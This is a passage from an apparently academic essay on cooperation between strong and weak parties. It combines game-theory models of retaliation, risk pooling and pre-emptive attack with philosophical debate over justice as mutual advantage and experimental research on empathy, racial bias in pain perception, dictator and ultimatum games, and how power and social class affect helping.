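The top of the fraction is what the strong party gains today by exploiting. The bottom is how far its income drops afterwards. With *e* = 10 and *c* = 6, the results are:

| What the strong party still obtains (*w*) | Harm the weak party can do (*h*) | Smallest δ at which cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0 | none |

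In the second row, the weak party can't hurt anyone but still has some protection, because the strong party loses 2 per round when cooperation ends. In the third row, the strong party doesn't need the weak one, but fear of retaliation exactly makes up for that. In the last row, where the weak party is in the position of Hume's creatures, the strong party neither needs nor fears it, so even an endless relationship gives the strong party no selfish reason to hold back.

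Suppose the strong party also has a painful illness that lowers its payoff by 3 in every round, whatever it does. Then *c*, *e* and *w* all fall by 3, but the differences between them stay the same, and so does the threshold. The strong party's capacity to suffer affects the result only if the weak party can cause the suffering or refuse help that would relieve it. A being that felt no pain but had money or plans to lose would respond to *h* in the same way.

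The formula also overstates the threat from the weak, because it assumes that they will retaliate in every later round. The tenant may in theory be able to inflict a loss of 6 on his landlord, but if he can't afford a lawyer, or fears that she will evict him first, she can safely treat *h* as much smaller.

### How much inequality cooperation can survive

*Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) studies a game in which the weak can withhold contributions but cannot attack. In each round, players receive an income and decide how much of it to pay into a common fund. The fund multiplies each player's contribution by that player's productivity and divides the total equally. With two players who both have a productivity of 1.6, each coin paid in returns 0.8 to each player. A player therefore loses 0.2 on every coin they give, but if both give a coin, each gets 1.6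 back.

Hauser and colleagues proved that full cooperation is possible only if every player expects to gain at least as much from the others' future contributions as from keeping her own income now. For the two players above, δ must be at least a quarter of the ratio of the larger income to the smaller. This minimum is 0.25 if their incomes are equal and 0.75 if one earns three times as much as the other. If one earns four times as much, no δ below 1 is enough, because the poorer player has too little to withhold.

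Some income inequality can help if the players also differ in productivity. Suppose one has a productivity of 1.9 and the other 1.3. With equal incomes they need a δ of about 0.37, because the less productive player is strongly tempted to keep his money. If the more productive player receives about 69% of the total income, they need a δ of only about 0.17, because the less productive player has less money to keep and the other player can withhold more from him if he keeps it.

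An online experiment with pairs of players supported the model. Pairs did best when the more productive player also had the higher income. In most of those pairs, the richer player matched the share of income that the poorer one gave, even though this meant giving three times as much. When the less productive player was richer, that player often matched only the amount the poorer one gave, and contributions were much lower.

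*What Math Tells Us about Social Dilemmas* (2024), from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, describes a more general model that some of the same researchers built later. In this model too, the total benefit can be highest when resources are slightly unequal, but equality always makes cooperation more robust. In both models, a person with nothing to contribute can still benefit if others keep the fund going, because the fund pays everyone. Street lighting also benefits people who don't contribute, but the owners of food and housing can choose whom to leave out.

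### Pooling risks

People who cannot threaten each other may still cooperate if each expects to need help some day. The anthropologist Lee Cronk, the psychologist Athena Aktipis and their colleagues have studied partnerships of this kind among Maasai herders in East Africa. A herder asks his partner for livestock only when he is in need, and the partner gives what he can spare without keeping track of debts. Sugden describes a similar practice in British working-class communities before the welfare state, where workers took up a collection when one of them was too sick or injured to work. In his model, a worker who fails to contribute loses his good standing, and the others won't support him if he falls ill before he has made up for it.

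Such arrangements work best when misfortune strikes one person at a time. If a drought kills both partners' herds, neither can help the other. Hume thinks that in a severe enough famine the rules of justice give way to self-preservation. So a shared danger can give people a reason to promise each other help and still leave them unable to provide it when the danger arrives.

The selfish reason to take part also disappears when one partner becomes safe. Suppose that in each round one of two herders needs help, and that a gift costs the giver 2 but is worth 10 to the receiver. Let *q* be the share of rounds in which the first herder is the one in need. He expects to gain 10*q* − 2(1 − *q*) per future round from the partnership, so giving now pays if

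δ ≥ 1/(6*q*)

If the two are equally at risk, *q* is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.33. Suppose the first herder digs a deep well and becomes the one in need only a fifth of the time. The threshold rises to 0.83, and once his share falls to a sixth, no δ below 1 is enough. He would then do better to leave, even though he can still go hungry and his partner needs help more often than before. If he stays, his reason is something other than insurance, such as friendship or a promise.

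### People who can neither help nor harm

Critics of justice as mutual advantage object that it excludes the people who most need justice. The philosopher Brian Barry thought that justice matters most where power is most unequal, which is where Hume says it stops applying. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argues that theories based on a bargain between rough equals leave out people with severe disabilities, people in poorer nations, and animals. In *Justice through Trust*, Silvers and Francis (2005) report the complaint that, for disabled people, such bargaining has inherent faults that cannot be fixed. David Gauthier, who based his moral theory on mutual advantage, accepted much of this. In a passage that Sugden quotes, he says that animals, the unborn and people born with serious disabilities fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality."

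Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, replies that the objection assumes only contributors may receive a share. He thinks a system of mutual advantage can do without that rule, and gives an example of one that protects everybody. Without the rule, he says, the theory may instead include too much, since it might require people to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some animals.

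Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, describes the game behind this reply, which Vanderschraaf sets out in his later book *Strategic Justice*. In each round, people are randomly paired as a provider, who has a good to share, and a recipient. An active recipient can reject a poor offer and destroy the good. An inactive one must accept whatever the provider gives, as in some laboratory bargaining experiments. Everyone who shares equally counts as innocent, and anyone who shortchanges an innocent person becomes guilty. Others then offer the guilty person nothing and reject his offers. Since every provider is sometimes inactive too, all of them do better if they share with inactive people than if they don't. Even a provider who meets only inactive recipients gains from the rule if he is inactive himself more than about 29% of the time.

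Eriksson objects that the providers would do better still by sharing with people who are temporarily inactive and excluding those who always will be, since the same amount of goods would then go to fewer people. It is usually easy to tell who has a severe and permanent disability. The threat of punishment could keep providers sharing with everyone, but selfish providers would have no reason to set up that punishment. Eriksson also considers the suggestion that vulnerable people contribute by giving love. She answers that their survival would then depend on making a provider feel loved, while the provider could mistreat them without losing anything.

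*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes three claims: that such a system cannot protect the vulnerable, that it doesn't guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them. Vanderschraaf's example refutes the first. The third matters most for predicting how a powerful agent will behave, and on that claim Eriksson's argument is strong as long as the agent is selfish.

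Sugden suggests how people who are not entirely selfish might come to include the vulnerable. He agrees with Eriksson that a person who can give help and one who can't would never make a bargain for mutual advantage. But workers who already run a sickness collection might think it inhumane to turn away a colleague who has never been able to pay. They would only have to change the rule from "everyone who is well contributes" to "everyone who is well contributes if they can". After that, self-interest would keep the rule in place, because a worker who refused to help the disabled colleague would lose his own cover. A little benevolence at the start could protect the weak for a long time. But this works only if the strong still need one another, because a ruler who never expects to need the collection would lose nothing by refusing to contribute.

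### Striking first

Mutual vulnerability can also make the strong more dangerous. Hobbes thought that rough equality of ability leads to war, because it gives people similar hopes and they become enemies when they want the same thing. Each then has reason to fear the other, and the most reasonable way to be safe is to overpower anyone who might become a threat, which Hobbes calls anticipation. Even people who would be content with little have to do this, because some others enjoy conquest and will eventually defeat anyone who only defends himself. Hobbes's solution was a common power strong enough to keep everyone in awe, but this leaves open how that power will treat its subjects.

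The capacity to retaliate therefore has two opposite effects. In the repeated game, a larger *h* makes cooperation easier to sustain, but it also gives the strong party more reason to attack first. Suppose the strong party would lose 5 by striking first, but would remove the threat. If the weak party could do 10 in damage, a selfish agent would strike first only if it thought the weak party was more than 50% likely to attack. If the damage could be 100, that threshold would fall to 5%.

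Patience favours cooperation in the repeated game, but it can also favour an attack. In the first row of the earlier table, the strong party gets 6 per round by cooperating. Suppose it could instead take a one-time loss to disarm the weak party permanently, then force it to work on terms that bring in 8 per round. The extra 2 per round is worth 2/(1 − δ) in total, which is 4 if δ is 0.5 and 20 if δ is 0.9. The more the strong party values the future, the larger the loss it will accept to stop being vulnerable.

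Rulers who fear the ruled have sometimes made concessions, as when elites extended the vote under threat of revolt. But Hart warns that a system run for a dominant group may become ever more repressive under the threat of upheaval. The outcome depends partly on the kind of harm the weak can do. A ruler can make himself safer by arresting conspirators and seizing weapons, but a landlord who evicts the only man able to run her pump loses the use of it. The weak are therefore safer when the strong need them than when the strong fear them, at least until the strong find a replacement.

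## Experiments on similarity, empathy and helping

When the strong neither need nor fear the weak, the weak depend on how the strong feel about their suffering. Psychologists have tested two steps in the argument from compassion, that people feel more for those who are like them and that this feeling leads them to help. Everyone in these experiments can suffer, so the results can't show how an agent without that capacity would behave, but they can test whether shared susceptibility is enough to produce concern. If it were, people would respond to a stranger's pain in much the same way whoever the stranger was.

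### Whose pain people feel

In *Racial bias reduces empathic sensorimotor resonance with other-race pain*, Avenanti, Sirigu and Aglioti (2010) showed white and Black volunteers videos of a needle piercing a stranger's hand. When the hand had the viewer's own skin colour, the nerve cells that control the viewer's hand became less excitable for a while, as if the needle had pierced the viewer. This did not happen when the hand belonged to someone of the other racial group. Researchers can measure the change by stimulating the brain with a magnetic pulse. According to National Geographic's *Racial bias weakens our ability to feel someone else's pain*, the effect appeared only at the matching spot on the viewer's hand, and touching the stranger's hand with a blunt piece of plastic did not produce it.

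Unfamiliarity might have explained the difference, so the researchers also showed hands coloured bright violet. Both groups responded to the pain of these unfamiliar hands. Viewers who scored higher on a test of implicit racial bias also showed a wider gap between their responses to the two racial groups. Avenanti and colleagues concluded that people react to strangers' pain unless prejudice interferes. That may be too hopeful, because unfamiliarity may also weaken the response. In *Their pain is not Our pain*, Azevedo, Macaluso and colleagues used brain scans and pupil measurements, and found stronger responses to the pain of own-race hands than to that of other-race or violet hands.

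A change in a hand muscle or a pupil falls short of concern. *Intergroup Empathy* (Čolić, 2023) reviewed the research and found that neural responses favoured people's own group in every study, but what people reported or did often showed no such bias. Researchers usually assumed that participants were hiding their prejudice. To test this without the embarrassment of racial bias, Čolić studied football fans. They showed no bias when they judged a rival fan's pain without any context, or when the rival had an everyday accident, but they did when the pain was part of the football rivalry, as in a foul. So group bias seems to depend on whether the situation makes the groups matter. Groups will often matter in how people in power treat others. A landlord, for example, deals with her tenant mainly as a tenant.

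*Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) cites research by the psychologists Mina Cikara, Emile Bruneau and Rebecca Saxe as evidence that the misfortunes of people from competing groups are more likely to evoke pleasure (schadenfreude) than concern. This matters for the argument from shared susceptibility because people who enjoy a rival's pain must believe that the rival feels it.

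In *(Not) part of the team*, Deist and Fourie (2023) assigned sixty white South Africans to arbitrary teams that included both Black and white members. The participants felt more empathy for their teammates than for the other team, but they still felt more for white people than for Black people.

Making people feel vulnerable can widen the gap between their empathy for their own group and for outsiders. In *The Impact of Incidental Fear on Empathy Towards In-Group and Out-Group Pain*, researchers frightened Chinese participants with unpleasant pictures of animals. The fear reduced their empathy for people of another race in pain, and the researchers found a similar effect between students of different schools in a second experiment. This fits Aristotle's remark that fear drives out pity, though he was describing terror and the participants only saw pictures. The fear also had nothing to do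 with the victims, so we can't infer from this result what happens when both sides face the same danger.

### Beliefs about how much others feel

People may also feel little for others because they think the others suffer less. In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) asked 92 white American adults to rate how much eighteen mishaps, such as slamming a hand in a car door, would hurt them, and then how much the same mishaps would hurt another person. That person was Black for some participants and white for others. Participants also judged statements about biological differences between Black and white people, eleven of which were false. About 73% thought at least one of the false statements was at least possibly true, and 58% thought this about the claim that Black people have thicker skin. Among participants who accepted more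 of the false statements, pain ratings were lower for a Black person than for a white one, even though all of them had just thought about their own pain.

In a second study, 222 white medical students and residents read about two patients, one Black and one white. About half accepted at least one false statement. Those who accepted more of them rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's on a scale from 0 to 10, and made less accurate recommendations for treating it. Those who accepted few or none rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, so the sample as a whole showed no racial bias in its pain ratings.

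The link between false beliefs and pain ratings is uncertain. FORRT's *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one failed attempt to repeat the research. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) made that attempt as part of a larger project, reported in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They replicated 54% of the studies they chose, and the effects averaged less than half their original size. Their project covered online experiments, so the failure counts against the study of ordinary adults rather than the one with medical students.

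The wider bias has better support. *What factors fuel racial bias in pain perception and treatment?* combines forty experiments with 6,252 participants, who saw pain less readily on Black faces than on white ones. Black participants showed the same tendency, so the bias isn't simply a preference for one's own group. In *Race and gender biases in assessing pain intensity and medication needs*, Chinese observers rated the pain of East Asian people lower than that of people of other races.

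Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain*, found that white and Black Americans, including nurses, assume that Black people feel less pain than white people. They traced this to beliefs about status and hardship rather than to race itself. If people think that a hard life makes others less sensitive to pain, they will tend to underestimate the pain of those with the least power. Rousseau suspected something similar about how the rich see the poor.

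### Whether concern leads to help

The American psychologist Daniel Batson has spent decades testing his *empathy-altruism hypothesis*, which is that people who feel for a sufferer help for that person's sake. *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* explains that Batson uses "empathy" for an emotion focused on the other person that fits how well or badly that person is doing. This emotion is close to compassion, and the motive he thinks it produces is close to benevolence.

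The main rival explanation is that people help to stop feeling upset. Batson separated this motive from concern for the other person by varying how easily participants could escape. In an early experiment, participants watched a young woman who seemed to be receiving electric shocks, and could offer to take the remaining shocks for her. If they declined, some could soon leave and others had to keep watching. Participants who only wanted to end their own distress would help if they had to stay but leave if they could, while those who cared about the woman would help in both cases, because leaving wouldn't stop the shocks. Batson found that participants with strong empathy usually helped even when they could easily leave.

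Powerful people can nearly always get away from the sight of suffering. A minister, for example, need never visit a prison. If Batson is right, the weak can therefore count on those who feel concern for them but not on those who are merely upset by their suffering. According to *Subliminal perception of others' physical pain induces personal distress*, Batson and his colleagues suggested that seeing physical pain tends to cause distress, whereas social pain, such as bereavement, is more likely to evoke concern. Physical pain is the most obvious experience that the strong and the weak share, but it may also be the suffering people most want to look away from.

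People might also help because they fear that others will think them callous. In 1986 Jim Fultz, Batson and their colleagues tested this by giving participants the chance to offer their company to a lonely young woman. As *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* describes, the experimenters told some participants to imagine how she felt and others to stay objective. They also varied whether anyone else would know what the participant decided. If empathy increases helping only because people fear disapproval, it should do so only when others would know their decision.

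*Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation* (McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough, 2024) repeated the experiment with 280 undergraduates. The instructions mostly shifted participants' reported feelings in the expected direction, but neither the instructions nor the promise of anonymity significantly changed how much they helped. Participants who reported more empathy did help more. Empathy may lead to helping, or kind people may tend to both feel more empathy and help more.

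McCauley and colleagues call this a "partially successful replication". They were less positive in their preprint, *Does Empathy Promote Helping by Activating Altruistic Motivation*, where they wrote that the results "sit uneasily" with the original evidence. The preprint's assessment seems more accurate on whether empathy causes helping, because the experimenters tried to increase helping by increasing empathy and did not clearly succeed.

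### What instructions to imagine can do

The result may be weak partly because telling people to imagine another's feelings adds little to what they already feel. McAuliffe and colleagues combined 177 comparisons from 85 papers. In most of the experiments, participants read or heard about one person in distress and then rated how sympathetic, tender or compassionate they felt. Experimenters told some participants to imagine the person's feelings and others to "remain objective and detached". In a minority of studies, a third group received no such instructions.

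Compared with the third group, which received no instructions, instructions to be objective lowered concern by 0.45 standard deviations, while instructions to imagine the other's feelings raised it by only 0.08, which could easily be chance. Most of the difference that earlier experimenters had attributed to imagination therefore came from participants who were holding their feelings back.

Ordinary people seem to feel concern for a sufferer without any prompting. But people whose work encourages detachment, such as judges, officials and landlords' agents, may learn to be routinely as detached as these participants tried to be for a few minutes, and so feel less concern. Detachment didn't remove concern altogether, however. In one large experiment in the review, participants who tried to be objective still rated their concern at 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.7 for those without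 instructions.

McAuliffe and colleagues limit their conclusion to fairly agreeable Westerners who have to consider one needy person in a sympathetic light. Most participants were students, and even the victims from stigmatised groups appeared as innocent or remorseful. A ruler, by contrast, usually has many subjects, often thinks that some deserve their troubles, and can avoid hearing about the rest. The review also cites brain-imaging studies of prisoners with strong psychopathic traits, who can presumably suffer as well as anyone else. Some of these studies suggest that such prisoners can respond to another's pain when asked to imagine it, but don't do so spontaneously.

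### Dividing money

People can say they care without giving anything up, so economists prefer to observe what they do with money. In a *dictator game*, one player, the dictator, receives a sum and decides how much to give to another. The recipient can't refuse or retaliate, which makes the game a simple model of one-sided power. Dictators typically give away 20 to 30% of the money.

Lönnqvist and Walkowitz (2019), in *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity*, gave 10 euros to each of 474 participants in a dictator game in Cologne. Participants could keep 8 euros and give 2 to a recipient, or split the money equally. Before deciding, about half wrote three sentences about how the recipient would feel and how the decision would affect that person, while the others wrote about the previous day's weather. The first group reported more empathy (an average of 2.7 compared with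 2.2, on a scale from 0 to 6). They also chose the equal split more often (37% compared with 31%), but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. If the difference is real, the writing task made about one dictator in sixteen more generous. Lönnqvist and Walkowitz say they would have needed more than a thousand participants to have a good chance of detecting a small effect, though their results make a large one unlikely. They also acknowledge that participants may have reported more empathy because they guessed what the experimenters wanted. Even in the empathy group, average reported empathy was below the middle of the scale, perhaps because there was little to feel concerned about. The recipient was another student in the same room, who would go home with 2 euros instead of 5.

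In dictator games, where one player decides how to divide money with another, players gave far more when the recipient was visibly suffering. In *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions*, Klimecki and colleagues showed players videos of people in distress and let them divide money with those people. The players gave away over 70% of it, and their giving increased along with their empathy. When other researchers showed participants images of suffering and then had them divide money with an anonymous stranger, they found no general increase in giving. Concern for one sufferer doesn't seem to make people kinder to everyone.

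Uncertainty about their own position seems to affect people more than thinking about someone else's. In *The influence of role awareness, empathy induction and trait empathy* (Herne, Hietanen and colleagues, 2022), Finnish participants chose how to divide 16 euros with a recipient. Some knew that they were dictators, the people whose choices would count. Others chose before a computer randomly made them dictators or recipients, knowing that their choice would count only if they became dictators. Those who knew their role gave 5.47 euros on average, and those who didn't gave 7.61. The share who gave at least half was 42% in the first group and 70% in the second.

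Self-interest doesn't explain the increase. A participant's offer has no effect on what she gets if she turns out to be a recipient, because her partner makes that decision separately. Each euro she offers costs her fifty cents on average, since her choice has an even chance of counting, so a purely selfish player would offer nothing in either condition. If the computer instead applied her own division and then drew lots for which share she received, she would have a selfish reason to split the money equally, as insurance against getting the smaller share.

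Herne and colleagues suggest that people who don't know their role pay attention to both roles. They may also have been more generous because half the offers would never take effect, which made generosity cheaper. The same experiment tested a writing task about the recipient's feelings. The average gift was 7.21 euros with the task and 6.19 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. With only 131 decisions, the researchers could not establish that uncertainty about roles increased giving more than the writing task did.

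Uncertainty had its largest effect on people who scored low on questionnaires about affective empathy or concern for others. It made almost no difference among those with the highest scores for affective empathy. If this pattern holds up, uncertainty about one's own position could protect the weak from people who would otherwise feel little for them. The pattern resembles Rousseau's claim that people pity misfortunes they might suffer themselves, although these participants risked only a smaller payment and were equals until the computer assigned their roles. People who already hold power seldom have this uncertainty, and applying Rawls's method to them runs into the same problem.

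## Experiments on power and response to suffering

The students in those dictator games had power over a few euros for a few minutes. Psychologists have also tested whether people who feel powerful in most of their dealings with others respond differently when someone tells them about a painful experience.

### How powerful listeners respond

Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008), in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, paired 118 American undergraduates with strangers of the same sex. Each participant spent three minutes writing about an event from the past five years that had caused them great emotional pain. The partners then took turns describing their events to each other, for about five minutes each. Nearly a third of the stories were about death or terminal illness, and others were about break-ups, divorces or loneliness. After each story, both participants rated their own distress,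 and the listener also rated their compassion and how distressed the speaker had seemed.

Before the conversations, participants answered a questionnaire about power in their relationships, with statements such as "I can get others to do what I want." Among listeners with a low sense of power, distress rose with the speaker's distress (β = .36). When one speaker was a standard deviation more distressed than another, the listener tended to be about a third of a standard deviation more distressed. Listeners with a high sense of power showed no such link (β = −.02). Compassion followed the same pattern, with a β of .31 for low-power listeners and −.19 for high-power listeners. The negative figure could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude only that powerful listeners' compassion did not rise with the speaker's distress.

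Speakers told more intense stories to the more powerful listeners, so milder stories don't explain the difference. The difference appeared even though all the listeners had just written about a painful event of their own. On Dido's view, having suffered should have helped them feel for someone else, though the speaker's and listener's stories may have involved different kinds of misfortune.

Van Kleef and colleagues also recorded how much each listener's heart rate varied with breathing. This variation tends to increase when people calm themselves, and in powerful listeners it rose with the speaker's distress. These listeners may have been calming themselves, though the researchers call this interpretation speculative.

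Powerful participants were happier to begin with, but controlling for mood did not shrink the difference. A failure to notice distress does not seem to explain it either, because the more and less powerful halves of the sample read distress about equally well. Listeners' ratings of the speaker's distress correlated with the speaker's own ratings at .22 in the more powerful half and .24 in the less powerful half. Both correlations are weak, so neither group read distress very accurately.

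Differences in motivation explained the results best. Powerful listeners were less interested in becoming friends with their partner, and when the researchers controlled for this interest, the less powerful listeners' distress and compassion no longer rose with the speaker's distress. So the powerful seem to have had as much cognitive empathy as the others but less motivation to respond. This evidence is not conclusive, because participants reported their interest in friendship only after the conversations, and feeling compassion may have increased that interest.

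If the motive does come first, the philosophical arguments from compassion and from reciprocity are more closely connected than they seem. Van Kleef and colleagues reason that powerful people are less invested in others because they depend on them less. A landlord who can do without her tenant would then lose a reason to feel for him as well as to be careful with him. Rousseau instead thought kings lack pity because they never expect to be ordinary men. The researchers did not ask whether powerful listeners thought themselves safe from bereavement or heartbreak, so the results can't confirm his view.

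The study has other limits. Van Kleef and colleagues measured power rather than assigning it, so some other trait may explain the results. For example, they suggest that powerful people may already have enough friends. Nobody in the room controlled what happened to anyone else. Even the less powerful listeners felt fairly powerful: the average score was 5.2 out of 7, and someone a standard deviation below that would still have been above the scale's midpoint. Nobody had a chance to help, so the results show how listeners felt but not how they would act.

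The study drew on the *approach-inhibition theory of power*, which Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed in 2003. According to this theory, powerful people look for rewards, think quickly, feel good and act without much restraint because they have plenty of resources and few people to stop them. People with little power face more threats and punishments, so they are watchful, think more carefully, feel worse and hold back.

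A review in *Psychological Bulletin*, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), combined 1,712 effects from studies with 269,534 participants and found good support for the theory. Power was more strongly related to approach tendencies than to inhibition tendencies, and it influenced behaviour mostly through people's moods and emotions. This is strong evidence that power loosens inhibitions, but the theory doesn't predict whether less inhibited people will be kinder.

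### When the weaker party has no power at all

In an *ultimatum game*, one player, the allocator, proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the recipient accepts or refuses. If the recipient refuses, neither gets anything. An experimenter can weaken the recipient by making a refusal destroy less of the money. Suppose the allocator proposes to keep 7 of 10 euros. A refusal normally costs the allocator all 7 euros, but it costs only 70 cents if it destroys a tenth of each player's share. If a refusal destroys nothing, the recipient has no power, and the game becomes a dictator game.

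*Less power or powerless?* (Handgraaf and colleagues, 2008) reports that allocators in a modified ultimatum game lowered their offers as the balance of power shifted towards them, but raised them again when the recipient had no power at all. If they had shared money only because they feared a refusal, they would have offered a powerless recipient the least. The researchers traced the increase to allocators feeling socially responsible when the recipient was powerless. *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings* describes a similar finding by van Dijk and Vermunt. Participants felt more strongly that they ought to share fairly in a dictator game than in an ultimatum game.

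These results count against the view that people treat others fairly only because they fear retaliation. In the repeated game, a selfish party has least reason to hold back when the other can neither help nor harm it, but in these experiments powerless recipients got better offers than those with a little power. The lower offers to weakened recipients suggest that threats still matter. *Power and deception in ultimatum bargaining* also found that allocators raised their offers when they were the weaker party. Recipients may therefore do worst when they have enough power to seem like opponents but too little to be feared. For example, a tenant who can complain, but probably without effect, could be treated worse than one who can't complain at all.

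Hume expected something like this when he wrote that the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat powerless creatures gently. But recipients in the experiments by Handgraaf and colleagues preferred more power to less and thought it would bring them more money, especially when the alternative was having no power. That preference seems sensible for anyone who doesn't know the allocator, because a powerless recipient depends on the allocator feeling responsible, while being able to refuse an offer gives some protection from any allocator with money to lose.

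Feeling responsible may do less to help the powerless when several people hold power together. In *Sharing with the Powerless Third* (Schwaninger, 2021), two participants bargained over how to divide money between themselves and a third person who had no say. Schwaninger notes that when bargainers care about others to different degrees, their joint decision may not reflect what each of them wants. For example, if either bargainer could block a gift and half of all people were willing to give, two randomly chosen bargainers would both be willing only a quarter of the time.

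### When the weak can act together

People who are powerless alone can sometimes resist as a group. In *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, Gordon and Puurtinen (2025) put 256 students in Finland into groups of four, each with one proposer and three responders. In each of 20 rounds, the proposer divided 100 points among the group and had to give every responder at least 10. An equal division would have given each player 25 points.

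From the third round on, responders in most groups could each put up to 10 points into a common pot. The more they put in, the more likely the proposer was to lose all the points kept in that round. The responders did not receive the lost points or get their own points back, so each was tempted to let the others contribute. In the easy version of the game, a small pot gave them a good chance of success. In the hard version, they were likely to succeed only if all three contributed the maximum. In the impossible version, they had no way to resist.

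| Version | Average points given away | Points for each responder | Rounds in which resistance succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 51 | 17 | none |
| Hard | 52 | 17 | 2% |
| Medium | 63 | 21 | 16% |
| Easy | 66 | 22 | 38% |

Before the players knew about the pot, offers did not differ significantly between the versions. Offers diverged as soon as the researchers explained the rules, before anyone had resisted, and proposers did not adjust them much when resistance later succeeded. The responders in the easy version were no needier or more deserving than the others, so the proposers were showing restraint because of what the responders could do to them.

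Proposers in the impossible version still gave away 21 points more than they had to, and fear can't explain that. But Gordon and Puurtinen did not find the extra generosity towards the powerless that Handgraaf and colleagues did. Responders who could not resist got about as much as those who had little hope of succeeding. Only sixteen groups played each of these versions, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Proposers may also feel less responsible for each of three people than for one. Gordon and Puurtinen cite evidence that people behave more selfishly when they have more subordinates.

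After the game, the researchers asked players how many points it would have been fair for the proposer to keep. In the impossible version, proposers answered 45 on average and responders 32. In the easy version, both answered about 30. These differences were not statistically significant, but if they are real, power affects what the powerful think is fair as well as what they do.

Responders also tried to resist less often when they were weaker. When offered only 30 to 40 points, they tried to resist 54% of the time in the easy version but 40% in the hard one. Those who resisted in the hard version came to tolerate lower offers as the game went on. The weak may therefore stop using what little power they have, giving the strong even less reason to fear them.

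### Whether power makes people more or less helpful

Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined experiments that made people feel powerful for a while, for example by giving them a senior role or asking them to recall a time when they had power. The experimenters then measured *prosocial behaviour* (acts that benefit others, such as helping, donating and cooperating). Across 48 papers, with 106 effects and 14,871 participants, Zhu and colleagues found no significant overall effect. Their best estimate was that power reduced prosocial behaviour by 0.08 standard deviations, with a plausible range from a reduction of 0.26 to an increase of 0.11.

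The average effect was close to zero, but the results varied far more than chance would produce, so the average may hide effects in opposite directions. When other people could see what participants did, power increased prosocial behaviour by 0.75 standard deviations. When nobody could see, power reduced it by an estimated 0.37 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance. Power also increased prosocial behaviour when an appeal stressed the benefits to the helper, but not when it stressed the benefits to others. If this pattern is right, much of powerful people's generosity comes from self-interest, and weaker people can't rely on it when nobody is watching.

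The figures for visible behaviour, however, come from only ten effects in four works. Two of those works list samples with the same sizes and proportions of women, so Zhu and colleagues may have counted some experiments twice. Their list of effects also contains about twenty negative estimates that lie outside their own confidence intervals. Zhu and colleagues may have reversed the signs of these estimates but not the intervals, in which case the overall average would still be correct.

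Other experiments suggest that powerful people don't help only to look good. In *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025) compared power with *status*, the respect that a person receives from others. In experiments with 824 participants, people in high-power roles were more likely than people in high-status roles to prevent harm or give help even when this could damage their reputation. In one experiment, they were also more likely to do so than people in low-power or low-status roles.

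Hadar and colleagues found a similar contrast in an anonymous dictator game with 150 participants. Those who felt more powerful gave more, while those who felt they had higher status gave less. In a further study, people with higher status on Twitter were slower to speak up for the benefit of others.

A likely reason is that other people can take status away, which makes someone with status vulnerable to their opinion. Here that vulnerability seems to have discouraged help that might prove unpopular. Power may free people from this worry and let them act on kind wishes as well as selfish ones, as approach-inhibition theory would predict. But most of the comparisons are between power and status, so the evidence that power hinders helping less than status does is stronger than the evidence that power makes people kinder.

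### Social class

Social class is an imperfect substitute for power, since a rich person need not control anyone, but it lasts for years and researchers can study it in very large samples. Poorer people are more exposed to many dangers, so if exposure made people kind, poorer people should help others more than richer people do. Piff and colleagues (2010) found that they did in the four studies of *Having less, giving more*, and suggested that people with less learn to attend to others' welfare to cope with a more hostile environment.

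Later evidence does not support this as a general rule. *Social class and prosociality* (Wu, Balliet and colleagues, 2025) combined 471 studies with more than 2.3 million participants in 60 societies, and found that better-off people were slightly more prosocial, with a correlation of .065. If class and prosociality both follow a bell curve, about 52 of every 100 people in the better-off half are also in the more prosocial half.

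Even this small difference depends largely on what people report. In *Supplemental Material for Social Class and Prosociality*, the correlation was .104 for prosocial behaviour reported by participants or people who knew them. For behaviour that researchers observed, it was .016, which could easily be chance. It was also close to zero for behaviour towards strangers, but .082 for giving or volunteering through organisations. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, notes that most of the studies took place in rich Western societies and many can't establish causes. Overall, class seems to make little difference to how much people help.

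But class may matter more in some situations. Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2026), in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, reanalysed the part of the same data that measured actual behaviour, from 679,721 people. The association between higher class and helping was less positive when people dealt directly with someone in need, and more positive when helping cost money. Stark and colleagues argue that working-class people often have to rely on one another for repairs, care and other practical help, and so come to see themselves as connected to others. If so, needing other people may teach a person to respond to them, which fits the finding that powerful listeners took less interest in a distressed stranger. Wealthier people can more easily afford to help, but they may also get by more easily without learning to respond to others.

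### Brief power and lasting domination

Power could reduce compassion without changing conduct much, because someone who feels little for a sufferer may still help out of duty or for their reputation. The studies also examined different situations. Van Kleef and colleagues measured each person's usual sense of power, while Zhu and colleagues left out studies that did so, and many of the experiments they included did not involve anyone in pain. The evidence on conduct comes from many more people than the conversations between students, so it deserves more weight on how powerful people act. The conversations are more relevant to what powerful people feel, but 118 students are too few to settle that question.

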